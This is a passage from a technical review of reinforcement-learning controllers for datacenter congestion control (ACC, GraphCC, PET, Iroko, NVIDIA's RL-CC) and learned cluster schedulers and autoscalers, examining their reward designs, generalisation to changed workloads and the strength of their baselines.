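Training begins offline, on synthetic incasts with 2 to 64 senders and on recorded traffic from storage, high-performance computing and distributed machine learning. Every switch starts with the same model and keeps training it on its own traffic. Online, the agent sometimes tries a random setting, with a probability that falls exponentially to protect live traffic. Yan and colleagues describe no mechanism that raises this probability again when the traffic changes. An agent that has nearly stopped experimenting could take longer to discover that another setting has become better.

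### What the reward prefers

A switch can't measure flow completion times, so ACC's reward combines two things it can measure locally:

$$r = w_1 T + w_2 D, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

$T$ is the fraction of the link's capacity in use. $D$ is 1 for an average queue of up to 20 KB and drops by 0.1 each time the queue passes 20 KB, 40 KB, 80 KB and so on. Yan and colleagues recommend $w_1$ = 0.7 and $w_2$ = 0.3 for their storage system. Here are two possible states of a 25 Gbps link, scored with these weights and with the weights swapped.

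| Utilisation | Average queue | Queueing delay | $D$ | Reward at $w_1$ = 0.7 | Reward at $w_1$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 KB | 32 µs | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 0.80 | 15 KB | 4.8 µs | 1.0 | 0.860 | 0.940 |

With the storage weights, the busier link scores higher. A packet arriving there waits about 27 microseconds longer, more than four times the average round trip of 6.13 microseconds between racks on ACC's testbed. That's a reasonable tradeoff for moving large blocks of data, but a database query that makes several requests one after another incurs the extra delay on each one. The ranking reverses when $w_1$ drops below two thirds, so the recommended weight is just high enough to favor throughput in this comparison.

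Under the storage weights, the steps in $D$ reduce the reward by 0.03 each time the queue doubles, which about 4.3 percentage points of extra utilisation can offset. The reduction is the same whether the queue grows from 20 to 40 KB, adding 6.4 microseconds of delay, or from 2.56 to 5.12 MB, adding 0.8 ms. Yan and colleagues had a good reason to space the steps this way. If $D$ fell in a straight line from an empty queue to a full 10 MB buffer, its values for queues of 15 and 100 KB would differ by less than 0.01, and training could hardly distinguish good settings from bad ones.

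The reward also uses the average queue over a step. A queue that is empty for nine tenths of the step and holds 200 KB for the rest averages 20 KB and gets the maximum score. But a packet that arrives during the burst can wait 64 microseconds.

More training doesn't fix this, because it only increases the reward the agent earns. If transactions dominate by day and analytics by night, one pair of reward weights will suit one workload better, and even a perfectly trained agent will make the wrong trade-off for the other.

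### Tests and a year of production use

| Where | Traffic | Result with ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed, 24 servers | Two senders to one receiver, 60% load | Average queue of 5.6 KB, against 20.4 KB (5/200) and 37.5 KB (100/400) |
| Testbed, 24 servers | Six storage workloads | Up to 30% more storage operations per second than with the vendor's setting |
| Testbed, 8 GPU servers | Training an image-recognition model | Up to 7% and 12% faster than with the two fixed settings |
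| Simulation, 288 hosts | Web search, 90% load | Average FCT 5.8% lower than 5/200 and 16.6% lower than 100/400 |
| Production, about 300 machines | Storage for financial services | About 20% more storage operations per second than with the vendor's setting |

ACC's gain depends heavily on the baseline, as AuTO's did. An operator already using 5/200 for web search would gain 5.8 percent on average and 15.8 percent for the slowest one percent of short flows. At light storage loads, ACC made almost no difference because the queues were too short for the switches to mark many packets under any setting.

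One testbed experiment changed the number of senders and flows every 100 seconds. ACC kept queues about ten times shorter than the fixed settings did and raised average throughput by 26.1 percent. In the intervals where a fixed setting matched the traffic, that setting did as well as ACC. The agent had already trained for four hours on various incast patterns, so the experiment shows that one policy can cover a range of familiar conditions.

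The production result compares the same service before and after the change, with no second datacenter as a control, while the operators were gradually adding machines and applications. In the abstract of the ACC paper, Yan and colleagues refer to well-tuned fixed settings, but they later report that the network had used the device vendors' suggested settings before the deployment. Ordinary tuning might therefore have achieved part of the 20 percent. A year of service is still good evidence that learning on live switches need not disrupt a network. It is weaker evidence about how ACC handles unfamiliar traffic, since Yan and colleagues say that RDMA applications usually run for a long time with similar traffic patterns.

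### An abrupt change of workload

A separate experiment tested ACC on unfamiliar traffic, using a model with no offline training. The network carried web-search traffic for 4.5 seconds, then switched abruptly to data mining. ACC's flow completion times were high for about one second, then fell below those of the fixed settings. The traffic switched back at 8.5 seconds and switched again at 9.5 seconds, but neither change caused a comparable disturbance. Overall, ACC's average flow completion time was 31.1 percent lower than with the fixed 5/200 setting and 56.2 percent lower than with 100/400.

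A one-second recovery lasts about 163,000 round trips between racks. In that time, a 25 Gbps link can carry 3.1 GB, or some 31,000 flows of 100 KB. An operator can ignore the loss if traffic changes once a day, and Yan and colleagues argue that operators care about long-term benefit. But if traffic changes every ten seconds, the network is recovering a tenth of the time.

Most bursts within a rack last only tens of microseconds, so a burst that triggers an adjustment may end before the agent has learned anything from it. ACC can change a threshold at every step, but it can choose well only if its policy already covers the situation. Online training helps with changes that last for seconds or longer.

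The experiment also recorded completion times only every 500 ms, so the end of the disturbance is uncertain by up to half a second. Yan and colleagues report only averages, with no figures for the slowest flows.

Only the workload change at 4.5 seconds introduced traffic the agent hadn't seen. By 8.5 seconds it had seen both workloads, so the later changes show that it retained what it had learned. One transition to a new workload can't show how recovery time varies, or whether a third workload would leave the agent stuck with a poor policy.

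Leaving out offline training makes the result hard to apply to the deployed system. A pre-trained model might recover faster because it has trained on many traffic patterns, or more slowly if it has nearly stopped trying random settings. A more informative experiment would pre-train ACC as for deployment, but hold back several workloads from training. It would then switch the traffic to each of these workloads and test two copies of the model, one that keeps learning and one that is frozen. Comparing both with thresholds tuned for the new workload would estimate regret.

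### PFC as the last guard

ACC leaves on priority flow control, which Yan and colleagues call the last guard against packet loss and poor performance. If an agent marks too few packets, the queue grows until the switch starts sending pause frames, which also delay unrelated flows.

A hardware test for a telescope camera gives an idea of what happens when a network relies mostly on PFC to control congestion. In *A Congestion-Aware RDMA Front-End for LST Advanced Camera Readout* (2026), three senders transmitted to one receiver at 10 Gbps. Each settled at about 3.3 Gbps with DCQCN on. When it was off, each alternated between full-speed bursts and almost no traffic, as pauses held it back or retransmissions stalled it.

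Some of the settings ACC can choose would have a similar effect. On its testbed, a switch sends a pause when packets from one incoming port occupy more than a ninth of the free buffer. In a switch with a 32 MB buffer and one congested queue that fills from a single fast port, the queue reaches this limit at 3.2 MB. If the agent has set $K_{\min}$ to 5.12 MB, the pauses begin before the switch marks any packets.

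An operator could remove such settings from the menu. *Dynamic ECN Threshold* (Yang, 2026) proposes a formula, with no learning, that continually computes the marking threshold from the buffer space available to the queue. The formula could also cap a learned threshold. In *EnvelopeTC* (2026), a general traffic-control design, a central controller sets bounds within which local agents learn online. Bounds limit the damage from a bad decision even when no monitor detects it and triggers a fallback.

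Link pauses can also distort training. When the next switch pauses a link, the queue grows and the output rate falls regardless of the marking setting, so the reward drops. Because ACC's 12 inputs don't include a count of pause messages, training penalizes a marking setting that may have been fine.

Better thresholds may not be enough to prevent pauses. In *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that DCQCN alone did not prevent sustained PFC pauses when ByteDance trained its recommendation models. Each flow was small compared with the switch buffers, but many arrived together. Marking only affects data that senders haven't yet sent. ByteDance kept PFC on and added a software limit on how much data a sender may have in transit. With the limit, they observed no pauses in the measured period, and the slowest one percent of parameter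 updates took up to 74 percent less time than over TCP.

### Should the switch keep learning?

Bernárdez, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2023) object to online training because nobody can know in advance how a network will perform after its agents retrain. Their system, *GraphCC*, is trained offline and then stays fixed, so a vendor can test it thoroughly and certify a range of conditions as safe. Each outgoing port has its own agent, and all the agents are copies of the same neural network. Before choosing marking settings, neighbouring agents exchange two rounds of short messages, which give them some information about congestion elsewhere.

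Bernárdez and colleagues trained GraphCC on one workload, based on Facebook's Hadoop traffic, in a simulated network of 24 hosts, then tested it on other workloads without retraining. The table gives the mean slowdown, which is a flow's completion time divided by the time it would need at full link speed.

| Conditions | GraphCC | ACC | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop with incasts, as in training | 2.84 | 3.25 | 5.76 |
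| Web search with incasts | 5.30 | 5.38 | 6.48 |
| Alibaba storage with incasts | 3.10 | 3.49 | 5.95 |
| Hadoop at 80% load instead of 60% | 3.41 | 4.27 | 7.01 |
| Hadoop with two failed links | 5.72 | 5.80 | not given |

The comparison is demanding for GraphCC because Bernárdez and colleagues retrained their version of ACC for every scenario but tested GraphCC on conditions it had not seen in training. GraphCC still had the lowest slowdown each time, though with slightly lower throughput. Its lead over ACC shrank from 12.6 percent on the training workload to 1.5 percent on web search, which has many more medium and long flows. Retraining GraphCC on web search would have shown how much of that drop came from the change in traffic.

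None of these runs changed the workload midway, so they don't measure recovery. They do suggest that a well-designed fixed policy can handle more kinds of traffic than ACC's reliance on online training would imply. But a fixed policy that does badly on a new workload keeps doing badly until someone replaces it, whereas ACC's disturbance ended after a second.

*PET* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps ACC's combination of offline and online training, but gives each agent two more inputs, the number of senders per receiver and the ratio of short to long flows, and drops the global memory to save bandwidth. A conference version, *Multi-agent Independent PPO-based Automatic ECN Tuning for High-Speed Data Center Networks*, followed in 2025. In a simulation with 288 hosts, PET's average FCT on web search was up to 3.9 percent lower than ACC's and up to 5.8 percent lower than with 5/200. If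 both figures come from the same load, ACC beat 5/200 by about 2 percent, less than the 5.8 percent that Yan and colleagues reported for a similar simulation.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated ACC's test of abrupt changes between web search and data mining traffic. PET's average FCT was up to 7.2 percent lower than ACC's for short flows and up to 2.1 percent lower for long ones. They present this as evidence of adaptation, but PET had already trained on both workloads. In another test, they disconnected a tenth of the links between switches for three seconds, and PET's average FCT was up to 26 percent lower than ACC's. This comes closer to testing an unfamiliar condition, because the pre-training they describe covers workloads but not failures.

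Another successor, HAECN, is designed to need less computation than ACC. The survey *Machine Learning Approaches for Active Queue Management* (2024) reports that HAECN splits the tuning between two levels of agents, which reduces the load on the switch and raises throughput by 24 percent compared with ACC.

### Marking in AI training clusters

Training a large AI model repeats the same communication patterns, which weakens the case for adaptive marking. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster for developing language models, whose engineers tried different thresholds on a small test network with two common patterns. They chose $K_{\min}$ = 2 MB, $K_{\max}$ = 10 MB and $P_{\max}$ = 1 percent, and left these values unchanged in production from January to March 2025. Only one organisation used the cluster, and fixed values are harder to justify where several kinds of jobs share the switches.

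Chen, Zhang and colleagues simulated such a case on 128 servers. They added a 30 ms burst of Hadoop traffic, mostly short flows, during language-model training. Their system, PARALEON, tunes DCQCN by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and keeps mainly those that help. It had lower delay than ACC during the burst and higher throughput afterwards. It also outperformed two fixed settings, each tuned in advance for one of the two workloads.

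PARALEON tries one setting per millisecond, and a complete search with the published parameters takes about 280 ms. The burst ended long before that, so the improvement must have come from a partial search. PARALEON also adjusts the network cards, which ACC does not, so its advantage may come from having more settings to change rather than from using search instead of learning.

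## Iroko and RL-CC: learned control of sending rates

ACC controls when switches mark packets, but a heuristic such as DCQCN still determines how much each sender slows down in response. Reinforcement learning can also set sending rates directly. Iroko, from 2018, trained a central agent in an emulated network. NVIDIA's RL-CC trained a policy in a simulator and then moved it onto network cards.

### Iroko's central agent

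Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Iroko*, present an emulator for comparing learned and conventional traffic control under the same conditions. It sends real traffic through virtual switches and links. A single agent receives the queue length, utilisation and active flows at every switch port. Every half second, it gives each server a share of its maximum bandwidth. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i \in \text{hosts}} \frac{b_i}{b_{\max}} - w\left(\frac{q_i}{q_{\max}}\right)^2 - \sigma$$

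where $b_i$ is bandwidth, $q_i$ is queue length, $w$ is the number of network interfaces, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shares, which penalises unfair allocations.

The simpler test network was a dumbbell, with two servers on each side of a single 10 Mbps link. Two of the servers each tried to send 10 Mbps across the link, so each should have been limited to 5 Mbps. The other network was a fat tree with 16 servers and 20 switches. Ruffy and colleagues tried DDPG, which AuTO uses for its thresholds, and two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They compared these with TCP New Vegas, which slows down when delay rises, and DCTCP, which they treated as the best that TCP could do.

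On the dumbbell, all three algorithms earned more reward than New Vegas and kept the queue short, and DDPG did best. Only PPO and DDPG ran on the fat tree, for about 14 hours each. DDPG did better there but settled on very low bandwidth, while PPO's bandwidth slowly improved but its results varied widely. None of the algorithms beat DCTCP.

The reward may explain DDPG's low bandwidth. If $w$ is 16, a queue that is a quarter full subtracts one point from the reward, which is the most a server can gain by sending at full speed. An agent that acts twice a second cannot drain a queue quickly, whereas DCTCP reacts about once per round trip. Sending little is therefore a safe way for the agent to earn reward.

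Ruffy and colleagues name instability and overfitting as reasons datacenter operators can't accept reinforcement learning. Their experiments demonstrate the instability, but they rely on earlier research for overfitting because their agents trained and ran on the same traffic. They suspect that DDPG did best among their agents because this traffic was predictable, and they expect PPO to do better on more random traffic. They also used mostly default settings, so tuned agents might have come closer to DCTCP's performance.

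### One flow among thousands

NVIDIA's researchers put the agents at the senders. Tessler and colleagues developed the method in simulation, and an overlapping team, Fuhrer and colleagues, turned it into RL-CC. Every flow has its own agent, and all agents run the same policy. When a round-trip time measurement arrives, the agent multiplies its flow's rate by a number, between 0.8 and 1.2 in the original version. Because each adjustment is relative to the current rate, the same policy can work on links of different speeds.

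Fairness is difficult because no agent can observe it. A flow with a tenth of a link can't tell whether nine others have the same share or one other flow has all the rest. Tessler and colleagues address this through the reward for flow $i$:

$$r_i = -\left(\text{target} - \frac{\text{RTT}_i}{\text{base RTT}_i}\,\sqrt{x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the flow's sending rate, and the base RTT is its round-trip time in an empty network. Suppose two flows have 64 and 36 percent of a link, congestion has doubled both round-trip times, and the target is 1.4. The larger flow's product is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is above the target, so the flow should slow down. The smaller flow's product is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is below the target, so that flow should speed up. If the delay stays doubled, both products are close to the target when each flow has about half the link.

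RL-CC subtracts a tolerance $\beta$ from the ratio of round-trip times, so that small random delays don't slow a flow down. When $N$ flows share a link equally and earn the best possible reward, the ratio is

$$\frac{\text{RTT}}{\text{base RTT}} = \text{target}\cdot\sqrt{N} + \beta$$

Fuhrer and colleagues used a target of 0.064 and a $\beta$ of 1.5, which give a ratio of 1.6 for 4 flows and 7.3 for 8,192. The ratio is meant to grow with the number of flows because, even at ideal rates, packets from many flows collide at random and form a queue that grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$. Keeping that queue shorter would leave capacity unused.

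The fairness argument assumes that flows through the same queue have the same ratio, which holds only if their base round-trip times are similar. If a queue adds 10 microseconds to each of two flows with base times of 5 and 10 microseconds, their ratios are 3 and 2. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 1.5 and 0.5, and both flows then get the best reward when the second sends nine times as fast as the first. RL-CC trained on a simulated network with one switch, where such differences are small. Fuhrer and colleagues recognise that base times vary with a server's position and suggest using queue lengths where switches report them, but they leave tests on complex networks to future work.

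### Why standard algorithms failed

Aurora does well when it has a link to itself. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora achieved 93 percent utilisation on a varying Internet link, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC, a common form of TCP. But when Tessler and colleagues trained two Aurora flows together in their datacenter simulator, the flows never reached a stable division of the link. Aurora's reward combines a flow's own bandwidth, delay and losses, and has no term that favours equal shares between competing flows.

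A better reward wasn't enough. PPO also failed with the reward above, and Tessler and colleagues give three reasons why standard methods struggle:

- All the agents change during training, so experience recorded earlier describes competitors that no longer exist. This rules out the replay buffers that AuTO and ACC use.
- Many methods estimate the value of a state, which an agent can't identify from its own flow's measurements.
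- REINFORCE and PPO choose actions partly at random, and when many flows do this at once, their rates don't settle.

Their alternative uses the known formula for the reward, so training needs neither a value estimate nor random actions. If $\delta_t$ is the target minus the measured product at step $t$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ move approximately in the direction

$$\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\right]\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(o)$$

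where $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the rate multiplier the policy chooses for observation $o$. A positive average raises the multiplier and a negative one lowers it. $\delta_t$ can never exceed the target, but it has no lower limit because delay can grow without bound. Training therefore pushes harder against congestion than against idle capacity.

### From 8 senders to 8,192 flows

Tessler and colleagues trained their policy on only three scenarios, in which 2, 4 or 8 senders shared one receiver. Training took two to three hours on a desktop computer. They then tested the policy with up to 8,192 flows and on two traffic patterns absent from training. The first was all-to-all traffic, in which every server sends to every other. The second was a long-short test, in which short flows interrupt a long one, which has to lower its rate and then recover.

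The table gives the simulated results with one receiver. Fairness is the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest flow's. Swift is a heuristic that compares delay with a target.

| Flows | Measure | Learned policy | DCQCN | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Utilisation | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| | Fairness | 95% | 56% | 94% |
| | Queueing delay | 8 µs | 11 µs | 26 µs |
| 1,024 | Utilisation | 90% | 100% | 89% |
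| | Fairness | 70% | 50% | 96% |
| | Queueing delay | 15 µs | 13 µs | 27 µs |
| 8,192 | Utilisation | 92% | 95% | Long periods of packet loss |
| | Fairness | 29% | 64% | |
| | Queueing delay | 42 µs | 12 µs | |

The policy generalised well, controlling a thousand times as many flows as it had trained with. PPO, by contrast, used 1 percent of the link with 128 flows and lost packets for long periods with more flows. But the policy's advantage over heuristics disappeared as the tests moved away from the training conditions. Tessler and colleagues treat differences of 5 or less as ties, and by that rule DCQCN matched or beat their policy on every measure at 4,096 and 8,192 flows.

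The reward partly explains the longer delay. Going from 128 to 8,192 flows multiplies $\sqrt{N}$ by eight, and the queueing delay rose about fivefold. The reward does not explain the loss of fairness, since it is highest when all flows have equal rates.

Performance declined similarly in the long-short test. With 2 flows, the long flow achieved 97 percent of its bandwidth, matching Swift. With 2,048, it achieved 56 percent, compared with 72 percent under Swift and 62 percent under HPCC, a heuristic that uses queue measurements from switches. The policy also dropped more data than either. These larger bursts appear only in the paper's appendix, while the main text illustrates tests with 2 and 8 flows, which the policy handled well.

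In NVIDIA's blog post *The Data Center's Traffic Cop*, Merritt credits the algorithm with at least 1.5 times the throughput of the best rule-based technique. That can't be true of the many-to-one or all-to-all tests, where the best rule-based technique always used at least 92 percent of the capacity.

### From a neural network to decision trees

Fuhrer and colleagues wanted to run RL-CC's policy on the ConnectX-6Dx, a network card whose programmable processors have little memory and can't do floating-point arithmetic. They calculated that a decision could take at most about 2 microseconds. They replaced floating-point numbers with integers and shrank the neural network, but decisions still took 400 to 450 microseconds because of its recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. They then removed that layer and fed the neural network the current and previous states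 instead, which cut the time to 17 microseconds but was still too slow.

The last step was distillation, training a simpler model to imitate a finished one, as Meng and colleagues did with AuTO. Fuhrer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on recordings from the simulator. The first tree roughly predicts the rate multiplier, and each further tree corrects some of the remaining error. RL-CC uses up to ten trees, each at most four comparisons deep, and the card runs them as a series of if-else instructions. A decision takes 0.9 microseconds, which is 500 times faster than with the recurrent network. Removing the recurrent layer made decisions about 26 times faster, and switching to trees made them about another 19 times faster.

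Fuhrer and colleagues also tested the policy on nine artificial combinations of past and present conditions. When a network that had been on target became congested, the policy multiplied the rate by 0.9. If the network had already been congested, the policy multiplied the rate by 0.94, which gave the earlier cut time to take effect. When congestion gave way to idle capacity, the policy multiplied the rate by 1.15. These reactions are sensible, but nine inputs cover very little of what a live network could produce. Formal checks on small models can cover whole ranges of inputs.

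### Tests on live clusters

For the hardware tests, Fuhrer and colleagues trained RL-CC on simulated many-to-one and all-to-all traffic, whereas Tessler and colleagues had held all-to-all out of training. Training still did not include the long-short test, real network cards or a two-level fat tree of 64 servers. Fuhrer and colleagues compared RL-CC with the card's built-in DCQCN and with their own implementation of Swift, since no official one was available.

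In the many-to-one tests, RL-CC had much lower latency than DCQCN and slightly lower goodput, the rate of useful data excluding retransmissions. In the all-to-all tests, it had higher goodput and lower latency than DCQCN. RL-CC also adjusted fastest in the long-short test, which ran on a separate cluster of seven servers. In a standard benchmark of all-to-all messages, it had the lowest average latency at every message size except 32 bytes, where it slowed down too readily.

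The next table gives the average number of packets lost per flow over a whole test.

| Test | DCQCN | Swift | RL-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one, 4,096 flows | 25.7 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| All-to-all, smallest test | 225.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All-to-all, largest test | 26.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Long-short, 100 short flows | 57.9 | 0 | 0 |

DCQCN's packet losses suggest that priority flow control was off. Operators often run DCQCN with it on, so the comparison may understate how well DCQCN performs in those networks. Swift came closer to RL-CC's performance, but RL-CC matched or beat it in every case.

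In the many-to-one and all-to-all tests, RL-CC lost packets only while the flows were starting up. These losses hardly matter over a 60-second test, but in a datacenter full of short bursts, flows start constantly and many finish before their rates can settle. Repeated brief incasts would have been a harder test for RL-CC.

### Traffic, simulator or trees?

If RL-CC failed in a real datacenter, the cause could be unfamiliar traffic, a simulator that differs from the hardware, or decision trees that copy the neural network imperfectly. The published experiments test some of these possibilities more thoroughly than others.

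The two teams focused most on unfamiliar traffic, which they tested with the larger flow counts and the held-out patterns, but all of these patterns are synthetic and orderly. Neither team replayed recorded traffic from storage or database services, or switched workloads during a run, as Yan and colleagues did with ACC. They also did not search for traffic that harms their controllers' performance, although attackers have found such weaknesses in learned Internet controllers.

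The simulator models a single switch, so it leaves out how congestion spreads through a larger network. The 64-server tests show that this omission didn't ruin performance on the patterns tried, but they don't measure how much it reduced performance. An earlier hardware test by Tessler and colleagues gives a rough comparison. With 1,024 flows and one receiver, an integer version of their policy used 97 percent of the link in simulation and 82 percent on real cards. Its decisions took about 400 microseconds on the cards, instead of the 1 microsecond assumed in simulation. But DCQCN, which had no such delay, also fell, from 100 to 86 percent, so most of the drop may come from differences between the simulated and real networks that affect any controller.

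Errors in copying the neural network into trees received the least scrutiny. Fuhrer and colleagues compared the two in simulation, with 8 to 2,048 flows, and found that they performed equally well. But the trees learn by minimising the average error over recorded states, so rare states have little effect on training. For example, if the neural network would multiply the rate by 0.9 in one state out of 100,000 and the trees would multiply it by 1.1, the mean squared error would rise by only 0.0000004. If that state lasted for ten decisions, the trees would end up sending more than seven times as fast as the neural network. After a mistake, the trees may also reach states that the neural network never visited, for which they have no training examples.

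RL-CC could have used the extra weighting of risky states that Meng and colleagues applied to AuTO. One advantage of trees in unfamiliar states is that each tree can only return values stored in its leaves, so an extreme input can't produce an arbitrarily extreme rate change.

Three of RL-CC's developers later proposed a method that would avoid copying. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal (2024) train boosted trees directly by reinforcement learning, adding a tree at each training step. They report that the trees coped better than neural networks with unfamiliar states, but they tested them on games and standard control tasks, not networks. The policy would also soon have more than the ten trees that RL-CC used on its card, so it would still need some form of compression.

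### RL-CC in products

In 2022, Tessler and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was turning their algorithm into a product for some of the world's largest datacenters. There is no public confirmation that this happened. NVIDIA's *ZTR-RTT Congestion Control Algorithm Overview v1.0* (2024) names a different algorithm, ZTR-RTT, as the company's default. NVIDIA's *Congestion Control Infrastructure* (2026) lists DCQCN and ZTR-RTT as the two built-in algorithms for its network cards. NVIDIA keeps DCQCN for compatibility with older systems. ZTR-RTT adds precise round-trip time measurements to DCQCN's feedback, and its description mentions no learned component.

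RL-CC could be in use without appearing on that list. Customers can load their own algorithms onto the cards, and NVIDIA also ships a separate congestion control package called SPCX-CC, whose release note gives no details of the algorithm. Fuhrer and colleagues published a trained RL-CC network and the distillation script, so outsiders can examine the policy. But the simulator is proprietary, which makes it much harder for them to repeat the training or add the missing traffic.

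Interest in the approach continues. *Congestion control RDMA netdev* (Kashyap, 2025), an Intel presentation on congestion control for RDMA, includes deep reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's newer ConnectX-8 card, presented at Hot Chips (2025), also runs congestion control on programmable processors. But recent public accounts of large RDMA networks, including those from ByteDance and the SAKURAONE cluster, still describe DCQCN.

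## Learned resource managers tested on changed workloads

The gains of AuTO, ACC and RL-CC depended heavily on how well researchers had tuned the baseline heuristics, so it is hard to tell whether learned controllers lose more than heuristics when conditions change. Two studies from 2026 test this directly. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar) re-evaluates three influential learned controllers, and *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* benchmarks six reinforcement-learning algorithms.

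Both studies are about allocating computing resources, such as processors or copies of a program. Their lessons about late measurements, weak baselines and tests at a single setting also apply to networks, because the control loop is the same. The sizes of the gains and losses don't carry over. An autoscaler, which decides how many copies of a program to run, acts every few seconds or more, while a congestion controller can correct a bad decision within microseconds. An autoscaler is also usually the only one controlling its service, whereas thousands of congestion controllers may share a link.

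### DeepRM, Decima and the Rossi autoscaler

DeepRM comes from Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues' *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It decides which waiting jobs to start on a simulated cluster. Each job has a known duration and needs known amounts of two resources. The neural network receives details of the first ten waiting jobs and a count of the rest. Its reward at each step is

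$$r_t = -\sum_{j \in J_t} \frac{1}{T_j}$$

where $J_t$ is the set of unfinished jobs and $T_j$ is the time job $j$ needs once it starts. A two-step job that spends six steps in the system contributes −1/2 six times, or −3 in total. Its slowdown, the time from arrival to completion divided by $T_j$, is 3, so maximising the reward minimises total slowdown.

DeepRM learned to hold back long jobs so that short ones could start as soon as they arrived. In 23.4 percent of time steps at 110 percent load, it left a job waiting even though it had room for it. This suits the training workload, which had four short jobs for every long one. If short jobs became rare, the reserved capacity would sit idle. The DeepRM paper says the policy needs retraining when the workload changes notably.

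*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, which schedules jobs whose stages depend on one another, such as a database query that must read two tables before joining them. Decima chooses which stage runs next and how many worker processes each job gets. On a 25-machine cluster running Spark, a data-processing system, its average job completion time was 21 percent lower than that of the best heuristic, which gives job $i$ a share of the workers proportional to $W_i^{\alpha}$, where $W_i$ is the job's total work. The researchers retuned $\alpha$ for each experiment, which makes this a stronger baseline than the fixed settings in the AuTO and ACC experiments.

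*Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) describes an autoscaler that changes both the number of containers running an application and the resources each one gets. A container is a packaged program that runs in isolation from others on the same machine. The version that Khilji and colleagues tested stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, so it isn't deep reinforcement learning. It keeps learning while in use, and its cost function weights missed performance targets at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and reconfigurations at 0.01.

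### Decima under a heavier load

The Decima paper includes a test in which a learned policy lost to a heuristic after the workload changed. A new job arrived every 45 seconds on average, and the learned policies differed only in the arrival rates they had trained on.

| Controller | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 45 s | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained on intervals from 42 to 75 s and given the interval as an input | 76.6 s |
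| Decima, trained on intervals from 42 to 75 s | 82.3 s |
| Tuned heuristic | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained on arrivals every 75 s | 104.8 s |

In the test, jobs arrived every 45 seconds and kept the cluster about 85 percent busy. A policy trained on jobs arriving every 75 seconds, or roughly 51 percent load, took 60 percent longer to complete jobs than one trained on 45-second arrivals, and 15 percent longer than the heuristic. A policy trained on an underused cluster has probably learned to give jobs extra workers even when they add little speed, which creates a backlog when workers are scarce.

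After training on mixed arrival rates, Decima regained a lead of 10 percent over the heuristic, or 16 percent when it also received the arrival interval. But the test interval was within the training range, so this result doesn't show how Decima would perform under loads outside that range. The heuristic also benefited from tuning.

### Nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues preregistered nine predictions, which means they fixed each prediction, its baseline and its statistical test in writing before running the experiment. They expected each of the three learned controllers to lose more than its baseline under each of these changes:

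- Delayed measurements, so that controllers act on old information. The lag for the Rossi autoscaler was 10 seconds.
- Heavy-tailed workloads, in which very long jobs are more common than in training.
- Perturbed inputs, with small errors chosen to change the learned policy's decision. The baseline received correct inputs. This is a mild form of deliberate attack.

For DeepRM and the Rossi autoscaler, the heavy-tailed workload used a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a job lasts longer than $x$ is

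$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{1.5}$$

where $x_m$ is the shortest possible duration. The mean is $3x_m$, so about 0.6 percent of jobs last more than ten times the mean. Under the exponential distribution, a common assumption in simulations, the figure is 0.005 percent. Among 100,000 jobs, that is about 600 very long ones instead of 5. Long flows pose a similar problem in networks. For Decima, Khilji and colleagues instead shifted the mix of job sizes towards a production workload from Alibaba.

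Each test had 30 paired runs, in which the learned controller and the baseline faced the same workload. Pairing removes the luck of an easy or hard set of jobs. For run $i$, the researchers computed

$$\Delta_i = m_i(\text{baseline}) - m_i(\text{learned})$$

where $m_i$ is slowdown, completion time or cost, so a positive value favours the learned controller. They estimated a 95 percent confidence interval for the average by repeatedly resampling the 30 differences. For the p-value, they randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. If the two controllers were equally good, the signs would be arbitrary. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter because nine tests give chance nine opportunities to produce a result.

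A prediction counted as successful only if the learned controller did worse than the baseline on average. This rule misses cases where the controller's performance drops more than the baseline's but remains higher. For example, if a learned controller leads the baseline by 10 points under normal conditions and by 2 points under lag, its score has fallen 8 points more than the baseline's, but the prediction counts as failed.

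### Seven predictions fail

The next table gives the average differences, including those from a later comparison of the Rossi autoscaler with a stronger baseline. A positive value means the learned controller did better. Tetris* is a heuristic that balances prioritising short jobs against tight packing, and static partitioning gives each job a fixed share of the workers. Decima's differences are in the simulator's time units.

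| Condition | DeepRM against Tetris* (slowdown) | Decima against static partitioning (completion time) | Rossi against its simulator's threshold rule (cost) | Rossi against a Kubernetes-style rule (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +24.5 | 3.0% better | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Delayed measurements | +195.7 | +716,396 | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy-tailed workload | +91.8 | +8,044 | −106.0 | −52.4 |
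| Perturbed inputs | +23.6 | +2,001 | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed against the original baselines. The two that succeeded were for the Rossi autoscaler under heavy tails and perturbed inputs, but that autoscaler was already performing worse than its baseline before either change.

Khilji and colleagues argue that this is not good evidence that learned controllers are robust, because the baselines often failed for reasons that would not apply to the controllers operators use.

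### How a weak baseline produced a large advantage

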